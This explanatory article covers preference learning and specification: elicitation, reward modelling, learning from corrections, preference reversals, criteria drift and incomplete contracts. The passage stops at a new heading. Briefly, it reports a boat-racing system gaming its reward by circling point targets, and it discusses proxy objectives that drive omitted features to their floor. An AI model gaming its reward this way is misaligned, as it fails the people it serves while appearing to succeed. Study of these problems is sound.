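# Why people cannot state all their preferences in advance, and how learning from corrections compares with asking and with reward modelling

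## What are the ways of telling a machine what you want?

Preference learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a system can find out what a person wants and act on it. It developed around software that helps people choose products, and now also covers AI assistants that write, program and shop for people. The central difficulty is that people leave out much of what they want when they assign a task, partly because they do not know it yet.

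Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight that arrives by 15:00. The assistant proposes one that lands at 14:30 with a change of planes, and she turns it down because she dislikes the connecting airport. She had not mentioned that airport in her request, and had not thought about it until she saw the proposal. In *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints* (2005), Faltings, Pu and Zhang argued that people often become aware of a preference only when a proposal violates it. The case here combines two examples from that paper.

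The assistant could have found out about the airport in four ways. The traveller could have mentioned it in the request, or the assistant could have asked. Its developers could have trained it on many people's choices between trips, so that it had some idea of what travellers tend to dislike. Or it could propose a trip and learn from the objection, as it did.

### Preferences and features

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome over another, whether or not the person has stated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats a preference as a subjective comparison, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The traveller's dislike of the airport is an *implicit preference* because it affects how she judges the trip, but she did not state it.

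She may have held that preference all along and forgotten to mention it, or it may have formed only when she saw the trip. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of AI assistants in shopping and travel planning, includes both cases. In its opening example, a user who wants a flight to New York forgets to give the dates, and doesn't realise they need checked luggage until the assistant shows an option that includes it. *AcCoRD* claims that direct questions cannot bring out a preference that forms this way. Taken literally, that is too strong, since "will you be checking a bag?" could prompt the same thought, but the assistant would have to think of luggage before it could ask.

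The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) uses "implicit preference" differently, for a preference that a system infers from behaviour or context, and "explicit preference" for one that the user states directly. It makes more sense to define an implicit preference by what the person left unsaid, because the traveller would dislike the airport even if no system inferred it.

A *feature* is one aspect of an outcome that a person may care about, such as price, arrival time or transfer airport. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) describe a user by the set of features on which she has formed a preference so far. At the time of the request, the traveller's set includes arrival time but not transfer airport. The four methods differ in how many of these preferences the user must have formed, and by when.

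### Four methods

In *upfront specification*, the traveller describes what she wants before the system acts, in a prompt, a form, a rule file or (if she is a programmer) a hand-written objective. She has to know every preference that will turn out to matter, and do all the work before she has seen a single trip. This method takes the least effort if she remembers the airport, because she only has to add a clause to her request, but she gets no reminder if she forgets. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, make the same complaint that written prompts and sets of labelled examples leave the user with the burden of making the specification complete.

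*Explicit elicitation* means finding out a person's preferences by asking questions chosen for that purpose. The system usually asks them before it shows the traveller any trips. She no longer has to foresee which features matter, but she does need an answer to each question, and sometimes she will make one up. Faltings and colleagues imagine a tool that asks for a departure time when the traveller cares only about being at her destination by 15:00. She assumes that the journey involves a change of planes and takes about five hours, so she answers 10:00. A search based on that answer misses a new direct flight that leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30, so her honest answer leaves her worse off than giving no answer would have.

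People also cannot answer some questions without help. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater, then asked each of them ten questions, one per feature. Participants could answer straight away or ask for examples or a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The purchase was imaginary and asking for help carried no penalty, which may have inflated the number of requests. Still, an assistant that can only ask questions would probably have missed some of what these people turned out to want.

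In *reward modelling*, the developers start the process, long before the traveller uses the machine. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores outputs, and developers usually fit it to many people's choices between pairs of outputs. The people choosing, mostly paid annotators, do not have to describe what they want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook on training language models this way, explains that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The annotators do the work, and whoever hires them pays for it. Lambert's example of a smaller data contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The traveller does not have to know or do anything, but she gets a model of what people generally like. It may well favour short connections, but it will not reflect her dislike of a particular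 airport unless plenty of annotators share it.

A *correction* is a person's change to, or stated objection to, something the system has done or proposed. The system acts first, and the traveller decides whether to respond. She needs only to recognise what is wrong with the trip in front of her, and if she notices nothing wrong, she has nothing to do. Corrections need not be verbal. Editing a draft is a correction, and so is pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop. Programmers constantly correct AI coding assistants. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tries to turn such corrections into lasting rules, gives the example of a user who tells the assistant to clean up temporary files before finishing.

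*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) draws two distinctions that help to place corrections among the other methods. People may volunteer feedback or give it when asked, and it may be about something they have observed or something hypothetical. The traveller volunteered her objection, which was about a trip she had seen. She was asked about departure times, and her answer was about a hypothetical trip. Because a person who corrects chooses when to speak, her silence can also be informative. A system may read it as agreement, although she may have stopped reading.

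One weakness of corrections is that the system must get something wrong first. That is harmless if the assistant has only proposed an itinerary, but expensive if it has already bought the ticket. Corrections can also be ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that when someone pushes a robot onto a new path, many features of the motion change at once, and the robot cannot tell which of them the person cared about. Similarly, if the traveller rejects the trip without explanation, she might be objecting to the airport, the airline or the length of the wait.

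Most real assistants combine these methods. For example, a chat assistant trained with a reward model receives a prompt, may ask a question, and produces a draft, which the user then corrects. Li and colleagues suggest judging any way of specifying a task by how closely the system ends up matching the person's own judgements and how much effort the person spends getting it there. That effort depends partly on timing, because someone who specifies everything upfront spends effort on features that may never come up. Faltings and colleagues note that when people react to examples instead, most undesirable options never appear, so nobody has to rate them.

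### Utility as a weighted sum

Comparing the methods more exactly requires some way of writing preferences down. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. The simplest useful version scores an outcome x on each feature, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

u(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

Let f₁ be 1 if the trip arrives by 15:00 and 0 otherwise. Let f₂ be 1 if the trip changes planes at the airport the traveller dislikes and 0 otherwise. Suppose her weights are 2 for arriving on time and −1 for changing planes at that airport.

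| Trip | Arrives by 15:00 (f₁) | Uses the disliked airport (f₂) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lands 14:30, changes elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2 |
| B: lands 14:30, changes at the disliked airport | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 |
| C: lands 16:00, changes elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 2 × 0 − 1 × 0 = 0 |

She ranks A above B and B above C, but her request mentioned only the arrival time. An assistant that treats the request as complete in effect gives the airport a weight of zero, so A and B both score 2. If B has any small advantage, such as a slightly lower fare, the assistant will follow her instruction perfectly and pick B, even though she prefers A.

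A plain sum assumes that each feature counts for the same amount whatever the other features are, but people's preferences often depend on how features combine. Faltings and colleagues mention a car buyer who likes black, but only if the bumper is chrome, because a black bumper scratches easily. Decision theorists handle such cases by adding terms for combinations of features. The full formula has seven terms for three features and could have 1,023 for ten, which helps explain why nobody asks a customer for a complete utility function.

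Such a function may not exist at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms (for instance, that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), a single utility function represents them. Lambert argues in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that real preferences largely break these conditions, since they drift over time and depend on how someone frames the choice. The weighted sum is best taken as an approximation of what a person wants at one moment, which is usually enough for choosing a flight.

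### Reading a choice as evidence

A system never sees the weights. It sees what people choose, and people do not always choose the option with the higher utility, because they overlook things or misjudge them. The usual way to allow for this is the noisy-choice rule. If a person faces a set of options, the probability that she chooses A is

P(choose A) = exp(βu(A)) / Σ exp(βu(x)),

where the sum runs over every option x in the set, including A itself. The number β measures how reliably her choices follow her utilities. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time.

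Take trips A and B, with utilities 2 and 1, and let β = 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the traveller chooses A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. With β = 5, the probability is above 99%. If trip C joins the list at β = 1, the probability of A falls to about 67%, because the traveller sometimes chooses even a poor option. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone cares a great deal or chooses carefully.

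The assistant can also use the same rule in reverse, to infer the weights from a choice. Suppose it thinks the traveller is equally likely to mind the airport (weight −1) or be indifferent to it (weight 0), and she then picks A over B without saying why. A traveller who minds would pick A 73% of the time and an indifferent one 50% of the time, so this one choice raises the probability that she minds only from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50), or about 59%.

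Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one rule covers many kinds of feedback, provided the system can identify the options the person was choosing among. When an annotator compares two outputs for a reward model, the options are those two outputs. They are less clear when someone makes a correction. On a cautious reading, she chose between the original attempt and her corrected version, so a traveller who replaces trip B with trip A has shown only that she prefers A to B. On a bolder reading, she chose A from all the changes she could have made, so A probably beats every other trip on offer. The bolder reading lets the system learn more from a single correction, but it is wrong if she never scrolled down to the other trips.

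### Where specification by correction comes from

*Specification by correction* means building up a description of what someone wants from their corrections to a machine's attempts. Researchers have studied it under several names, including example critiquing (in recommender systems), coactive learning (in machine-learning theory) and learning from edits (in work on writing assistants).

Methods of asking people for their preferences grew out of decision analysis. In 1976 Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out a procedure for measuring a person's utility function through a long series of questions. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives a typical one: all else being equal, is it better to live in 30 square metres an hour from the city centre or 20 square metres five minutes away? The answers can yield a precise model, but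 the process is arduous, and even professionals give inconsistent answers. Many recommender systems instead asked for as little as possible and inferred people's tastes from ratings and past purchases. Example critiquing falls between these two approaches. From the late 1990s, systems such as the Automated Travel Assistant showed people actual options and let them respond with remarks such as "like this, but cheaper".

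Faltings and colleagues built a travel planner, ISY-travel, on the same principle. The traveller entered dates and destinations, and the tool listed 30 trips, initially ranked by common-sense preferences such as a low price and few connections. She could then add a preference about anything she saw in the list, change its weight or delete it, and ask for 30 new trips. A traveller who had never thought about transfer airports could notice one she disliked in the first list and have the tool take that into account in the next.

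## Why can people not state all their preferences in advance?

A traveller who leaves the transfer airport out of her request may have forgotten about it, may be unable to put her dislike into words, or may not have formed an opinion of it yet. A question can also lead her to state the wrong thing, such as a departure time when she only cares about when she arrives. These four problems need different remedies. A reminder is enough if she forgot, but it helps little if she knows nothing about the airport.

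### Preferences that do not come to mind

People who read social media every day presumably know a lot about which posts they like, so when their descriptions leave out a preference, it is probably more often because they failed to recall it than because they didn't know it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted. A language model used the descriptions to pick and rank real posts from the network Bluesky. An AI interviewer then asked a randomly chosen group of participants what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and which kinds of post they would or would not want. The others wrote a new description alone, with instructions similar to the interviewer's.

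Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first one, and 23% were neutral. Those who worked alone split almost evenly. So a second attempt with general advice did little good, but specific questions, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light humour, helped. Popowski and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the planning fallacy, the tendency to plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong, so that someone who asks for "funny posts" pictures the good ones. But the interviewer also suggested examples, so some participants may have formed new preferences instead of remembering old ones. It is also unclear why 29% preferred the first feed, though the questions may have drawn out preferences they did not really hold.

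Recognising a forgotten preference is much easier than recalling it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for setting up automatic checks on a language model's output. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised to find the criteria they wanted among those EvalGen suggested. One said that thinking up such checks usually gave them writer's block.

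Experts also forget to state some of their preferences. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians to write criteria for judging AI answers to nutrition questions, first from the question alone and then after reading three answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand in the first round, but an average of 4.2 each in the second. They almost certainly cared about clarity before they read the answers.

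### Preferences that people can recognise but not describe

A *tacit* preference is one that a person applies without being able to say what it is. One participant in the EvalGen study could tell that none of the tool's proposed checks for a certain criterion agreed with their own grades, but was "lost" when trying to say what a good check would be. Another remarked that people know a bad output when they see it. Szymanski and colleagues similarly found that their participants often had definite reactions to an answer but struggled to turn them into statements that someone else could check.

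Even when people can put a preference into words, the words may not fully specify it. The practitioners were checking a model that extracted the names of people, companies and the like from tweets, and all of them had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to skip "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen wrote the same code for both, which checked for the hash sign and agreed with the second person's grades but not the first's. Shankar and colleagues count this as a tacit criterion, but I would call it an ambiguity, because a single follow-up question ("should Nike be in the list at all?") would probably have settled it.

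The difference matters when choosing a method. More questions will clear up an ambiguity, but they may not help with a preference that the person cannot describe. She can still choose between two drafts, or edit one, and a system can learn from that. Her choices also suggest why she cannot describe her preference. If she keeps choosing the same kind of draft but cannot say why, her preference is probably tacit, while erratic choices may mean that she has no preference.

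### Preferences that have not formed yet

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, start from the premise that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. A new hiker may want boots that will not slip, but she cannot have a view on lug depth (the depth of the sole's tread) if she has never heard of it.

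Saracay and colleagues sort features by what a person needs before she can form a preference about them. They take their terms from economists who studied how buyers judge quality. A buyer can check a *search* feature before paying and an *experience* feature only by using the product. She may never be able to check a *credence* feature, such as whether a car repair was necessary. Saracay and colleagues adapt the terms as follows.

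| Kind of feature | What the person needs before she can state a preference | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Only a question | Price or size |
| Experience | Some options to look at | The style of a sweater |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

Saracay and colleagues studied 25 people and ten sweater features to test whether people divide features up in this way. They counted a feature as a search feature for participants who stated a preference straight away or said "I don't care", an experience feature for those who asked for examples, and a credence feature for those who asked for an explanation.

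All 25 participants asked for help at least once. Eleven had features of all three kinds, and the other 14 asked only for examples or only for explanations. Every feature except gender fell into different kinds for different participants, although requests for explanations clustered around a few technical features such as shoulder style. An assistant therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of which features to ask about and which to illustrate.

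The higher success rate after examples (85%, against 75% after an explanation) does not show that examples work better, because participants chose their own form of help and may have asked for explanations of the harder features. Nobody was asked the same question again without help, so we cannot tell how many would have come up with an answer anyway. Any written reply counted as a preference, however casual. Someone who looked at the examples and decided that she did not care counted as a failure, even though she had learned what she needed to know from them.

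Saracay and colleagues recruited a small, mostly young sample by word of mouth, so the percentages may well differ elsewhere. The main finding still seems sound, since it requires only that ordinary buyers have no ready answer to some ordinary questions. Only seven of the 25 said they were very familiar with sweaters, and most people will know even less about mortgages or software libraries. Saracay and colleagues later built the same three kinds of feature into the simulated shoppers of CoShop, a test for AI shopping assistants.

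### Questions that ask for the means instead of the end

The traveller told the travel tool that she wanted to leave at 10:00 because it asked about a means (when to leave) rather than her end (arriving by 15:00). She had to work out which departure time would get her there by 15:00, and she did so without knowing about the new direct flight. She had not forgotten anything and could easily have described what she wanted. Faltings and colleagues credit the distinction between means and ends to Ralph Keeney's 1992 work on "value-focused thinking".

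People have many goals that a form has no field for. Faltings and colleagues mention how tiring a trip is, which depends on total travel time, departure and arrival times, and the number of stops. A traveller who wants to arrive rested may tick "direct flights only" and miss a trip with one short stop that would have spared her a 5 a.m. start.

People also distort their requests when no form constrains them. Popowski and colleagues cite research finding that library readers tend to phrase requests in terms of what they expect the library to have. Librarians have learned to treat the first request as provisional and ask what the reader is trying to do. The AI interviewer in the feed study likewise began by asking about the feed's purpose.

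This is the easiest of the four causes to fix by asking, provided that whoever writes the questions can guess the person's ultimate goal. Asking "When do you need to be there?" would have led to the direct flight. But psychologists have found that even when a question is about the right thing, the form of the answer can change what people appear to want.

### The casino experiment

Economists usually assume *procedure invariance*, which means that a person's ranking of two options does not depend on how you ask for it. If you would choose a over b, you should also put a higher price on a. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people in the laboratory often chose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. They then tested people gambling their own money in Las Vegas and reported the results in *Response-Induced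 Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972).

The game ran for ten weeks on the balcony of the Four Queens casino, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and a computer screen. Each player bought 250 chips, usually worth 5 or 10 cents apiece. The bets came in pairs. One bet in each pair, the "P bet", gave a high probability of a modest win, and the other, the "$ bet", gave a low probability of a large one. Both were worth the same on average. This was one of the pairs:

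| Bet | Chance of winning | Chips won | Chips lost otherwise | Average gain per play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 11 in 12 | 12 | 24 | 11 − 2 = 9 |
| $ bet | 2 in 12 | 79 | 5 | 13.2 − 4.2 = 9 |

In the first half of the game, the players chose one bet from each pair and played it. In the second half, they saw every bet again on its own and named the lowest price they would accept for it. A spin of the wheel then set the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, the player had to play it. Under this rule, players did best by naming their true lowest price, because a higher price could make them miss a good sale and a lower one could force them to accept a bad offer.

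Among the favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the $ bet. They chose the $ bet 255 times, and put a higher price on the P bet in only 25 of those cases (10%). Carelessness could explain some of these reversals, but not why most went in the same direction. Inexperience can't explain the pattern either, since seven of the 44 people who completed the game worked as dealers in Las Vegas.

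Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and do not adjust it downwards enough. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. They also included ten pairs of unfavourable bets, for which players had to say how much they would pay to avoid playing. Players who had chosen the $ bet over the P bet nevertheless offered to pay more to avoid it than to avoid the P bet in 76% of cases, apparently because they now started from the large possible loss. These reversals should have disappeared if players had simply inflated their prices because they enjoyed gambling.

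Such a person can lose money without placing a bet. Suppose he values the $ bet at 30 chips and the P bet at 10, but would rather have the P bet. Someone sells him the $ bet for 30, lets him swap it for the P bet, and then buys the P bet from him for 10. He again has no bet, and he has 20 fewer chips than he started with. Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that some participants in the early experiments persisted in their answers even though this made them "money pumps".

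Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. According to Slovic, David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections in 1979, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The two controlled for these and still found reversals. Later work traced most reversals to people overpricing the $ bet. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%, which suggests that asking people about money makes them give it more weight.

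The effect also occurs outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. An assistant that asks a traveller how much they would pay for each of two hotels may therefore get a different ranking from one that asks which hotel they prefer.

### Do people build their preferences or discover them?

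Slovic thinks that when a decision is important, complex or unfamiliar, people form a *constructed preference* in the act of choosing, rather than looking up the answer on a master list in their heads. He opens his paper with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches.

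To explain how people construct their preferences, Slovic draws on the psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson, who describe an "adaptive decision maker". This person uses whatever shortcut suits the task, such as going by the most important feature or ignoring whatever the options have in common. Her choice of shortcut, and therefore her preference, can depend on how much time she has, how complex the decision is and how the question is worded. Slovic and two colleagues concluded that people who design surveys of preferences should think of themselves as architects who help build preferences, not as archaeologists who uncover existing ones.

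The opposing view is that people have reasonably well-defined preferences, even if they have never put them into words, and that careful questioning will bring them out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980), call this an article of faith among those who study values, but there is some evidence for it. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Perhaps these people had stable preferences all along and needed practice to express them.

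The casino results do not rule out stable preferences. They are hard to reconcile with people reporting such preferences accurately, but reversals would also occur if people reported them with errors that depended on how they were asked. The market results are no more decisive, because a trader who loses money for every contradiction may just adopt a rule that keeps her choices consistent, whatever she originally wanted.

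A better test would be to show two random groups of apartment hunters different sets of example apartments, let both groups look around and change their minds for as long as they liked, and then ask everyone to rank the same new list. Similar rankings would suggest that people had discovered preferences they already had, while rankings that still reflected the first examples would show that the examples had helped to create the preferences. Researchers could also repeat the test with the same people a month later, starting each group with the other set.

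I suspect both sides are right, but about different preferences. Fischhoff and colleagues describe people as building specific preferences from more basic values, and *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011) notes that core values are often considered relatively stable. A traveller may always have wanted to arrive rested, yet form a preference between two connecting airports only when she sees them listed.

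Research on AI assistants does not always distinguish constructing preferences from discovering them. Saracay and colleagues write of users constructing their preferences, but each user in their formal model has a fixed target item from the start, and examples and explanations only make her aware of it. The model therefore describes discovery. The fixed target makes assistants easy to score, since there is a right answer, but it leaves out the possibility that the assistant's examples change what the user wants.

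The noisy-choice rule treats each choice as evidence about a fixed set of weights. If a person instead forms some of her weights while she is choosing, the system is partly measuring its own influence. *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people and AI systems work out the objective together as they go, and acknowledges that this could allow manipulation. One safeguard it proposes is a second AI system that alerts the user when the objective has changed without clear notice.

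### Criteria drift

Practitioners who used EvalGen graded the model's outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and they kept changing their minds about what counted as good while grading. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading.

The drift took two forms, and the same five of the nine participants showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. One of them also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

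Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria for judging outputs before looking at some. They also suspect that the criteria may never settle, because people adapt them to the model's behaviour, and a new model will behave differently. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme while grading assignments. However, the study is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, because it observed nine people in a short session on a task the researchers had given them. The participants would probably have started with firmer views about a product of their own.

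It is also unclear whether drift is an improvement. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that an occasional stray word does no harm, or they may just have got used to the model's mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues raise this question using the term *overfitting*, borrowed from machine learning, where it means that a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

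Their own study gives some support to both readings. Besides the dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models wrote criteria. After reading the answers, all the groups began to ask for things the answers already contained. For example, one answer opened by stating that a cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then wrote that an answer should say right away whether a product is an ideal choice. She may have realised something about what makes advice useful, or she may just have been describing the answer she had read.

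But the human participants also wrote criteria that went against what they had read. A dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them, so she cannot have copied that criterion from it. The language models' criteria mostly described what was in the answers and rarely went against it. Even a sound objection may be too narrow, though. A ban on two named diets would not cover the next fad diet. A system that learns from corrections has the same problem, because people correct only the faults in the attempts it has made.

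Szymanski and colleagues also suggest that reading the answers may have narrowed people's attention. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions before they saw any answers, and 0.6 afterwards. I find this evidence unconvincing, because the 0.6 includes only new or revised criteria, and the dietitians had no reason to write the same criterion twice.

Overfitting is usually checked by testing a model on examples it has not seen, and the same check would work here. Participants could write one list of criteria before reading any outputs, write another afterwards, and then grade new outputs from a different model. If the later list predicted those grades better than the first, the participants had learned something about what they wanted. If it did better only on outputs like the ones they had read, they had overfitted. Szymanski and colleagues did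 not test whether either list leads to more reliable scores. They recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs and return to them afterwards if there is time.

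## Can a longer specification close the gap?

Even a traveller who remembered every preference she has, could put each one into words, and never changed her mind could not write a complete request, however long she made it. Economists and legal scholars have studied the reasons for decades in their work on contracts.

### Incomplete contracts

A *complete contract* would set out what each party must do in every possible situation. Almost no real contract does this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas, delivered next Tuesday. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract makes no exception for either case.

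Such gaps arise partly because nobody can foresee every situation. The traveller would know what to do about a strike at her connecting airport if someone asked her, but she may never think of the possibility. Drafting also takes effort. If a clause takes five minutes to write and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, it is worth writing only if it would save more than 83 hours of trouble when it did matter. Other terms are useless because nobody can verify whether they have been met. She and her travel agent may both understand what she means by "a relaxing trip", but a court could hardly tell whether the agent had delivered one.

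People sometimes leave gaps on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may sign a short contract now and plan to renegotiate it. This is much like giving an assistant a rough request and correcting its first attempt.

Computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, argue that the same obstacles prevent anyone from writing a complete *reward function*, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour. Designers cannot foresee everything, their time is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to express some goals in a form that a system can learn from. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, for example, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, so they want designers to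 plan for them.

Adding terms to a specification can make matters worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. This gives teachers a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary and leave test scores out of the contract.

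### What happens to omitted features

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically. A person cares about L features of the world and wants as much of each as possible. She gives a robot (their word for any AI system) a *proxy objective*, a stand-in for her utility function that covers only some of the features. All the features draw on the same limited resources, so beyond a certain point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each feature also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

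Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy objective that rises with every feature it covers. If the robot improves the proxy as far as possible and settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, even if the person listed 99 features out of 100. If an omitted feature were any higher, the robot could still lower it a little and use the resources to raise a feature the proxy covers.

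The theorem does not imply that she loses anything. Suppose she cares about her total savings in two bank accounts but mentions only one of them. The robot moves all the money from the other account into that one, and her total savings stay the same.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which she is certain to lose. The first is that trade-offs must eventually turn bad. For any level of utility, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less to her than that level. (Formally, for every level u, the possible states worth at least u to her form a closed and bounded set.) The bank accounts don't meet this condition, because with an unlimited overdraft the robot could move any sum between them without making her poorer. Features with diminishing returns usually meet it. The second condition is that at least one omitted feature can fall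 low enough. How low it must be able to fall depends on the level of utility. If both conditions hold for a given level, however low, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will leave her at or below that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy objective.

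Suppose the features start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, with a floor of 0. Their squares total 80, which leaves 20 to spare. Suppose also that the system raises the two named features evenly and, when it needs more resources, lowers the other two evenly.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
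| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest true utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains wiped out | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, even as the system reduces diversity and well-being, because revenue and engagement started so low. It peaks at 20, the most the resource limit allows, and then falls. The last step is the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the proxy and subtracting 1.86 from true utility. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

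A longer list helps in this example. True utility ends at 10 if the designer names one feature, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three, and 20 with all four. So a designer who names three features ends up better off than at the start, even though the fourth falls to zero. The loss stays this small only because no feature can fall below zero. If an omitted feature could fall much further, and the system still gained by lowering it, leaving out just one could be disastrous.

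The model also assumes that the system optimises its objective as far as possible. An assistant that picks one flight from a list of 30 optimises much less, so its mistakes will usually be milder. The theorems apply better to systems that optimise one objective hard for a long time, such as those that rank content for millions of people.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy objective or switch it off. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot could ruin an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next check. The person's safest choice is therefore to switch it off at once. To avoid this, they also assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it wastes nothing and lowers an omitted feature only to raise a named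 one.

If the robot is efficient, the person can choose objectives that reliably help her by naming the features with the highest *sensitivity*, which is roughly the utility she gains per unit of resources spent on a feature. If returns diminish in the usual way, any small improvement in a proxy built from these features also improves her true utility. If she updates the list often enough, she keeps gaining until the features on it are no more sensitive than the most sensitive feature left off.

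In the recommender example, the sensitivity of a feature is 1 divided by twice its value. The sensitivities of revenue and engagement start at 1/4, and those of diversity and well-being at 1/12, so the designer was right to name the first two. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are all 1/10, and a designer who checks then can stop the system with a true utility of 20. Her objective was good at the start, but she needed to notice when it stopped being good.

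If the robot can also hold every unnamed feature constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. For each update, the person names only two features, the most and least sensitive. From the same starting point, the designer could first name revenue and diversity, which would both move to about 5.5 and bring true utility to 19.0. Naming engagement and well-being next would raise it to 19.9, and two more updates would raise it to 20. However, much of the gain comes from holding the other features constant, since even the original objective would end at 19.5 under that rule without any updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave alone a large set of features that nobody has listed.

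Updating also demands a lot of the person, who has to see the current value of every feature, including the omitted ones, and judge which of them now matters most. This may work if she left a feature out because it did not occur to her or was too much trouble to write down, but not if she left it out because she could not measure it. A designer who cannot measure community well-being, for example, will not see it fall.

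She must also react before the robot has gone too far, and the robot must not obstruct her. The model allows a feature to recover once the objective changes, but an assistant that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot restore it. The model also takes her utility function as fixed, so it does not cover preferences she constructs while looking at the results.

### Can background knowledge fill the gaps?

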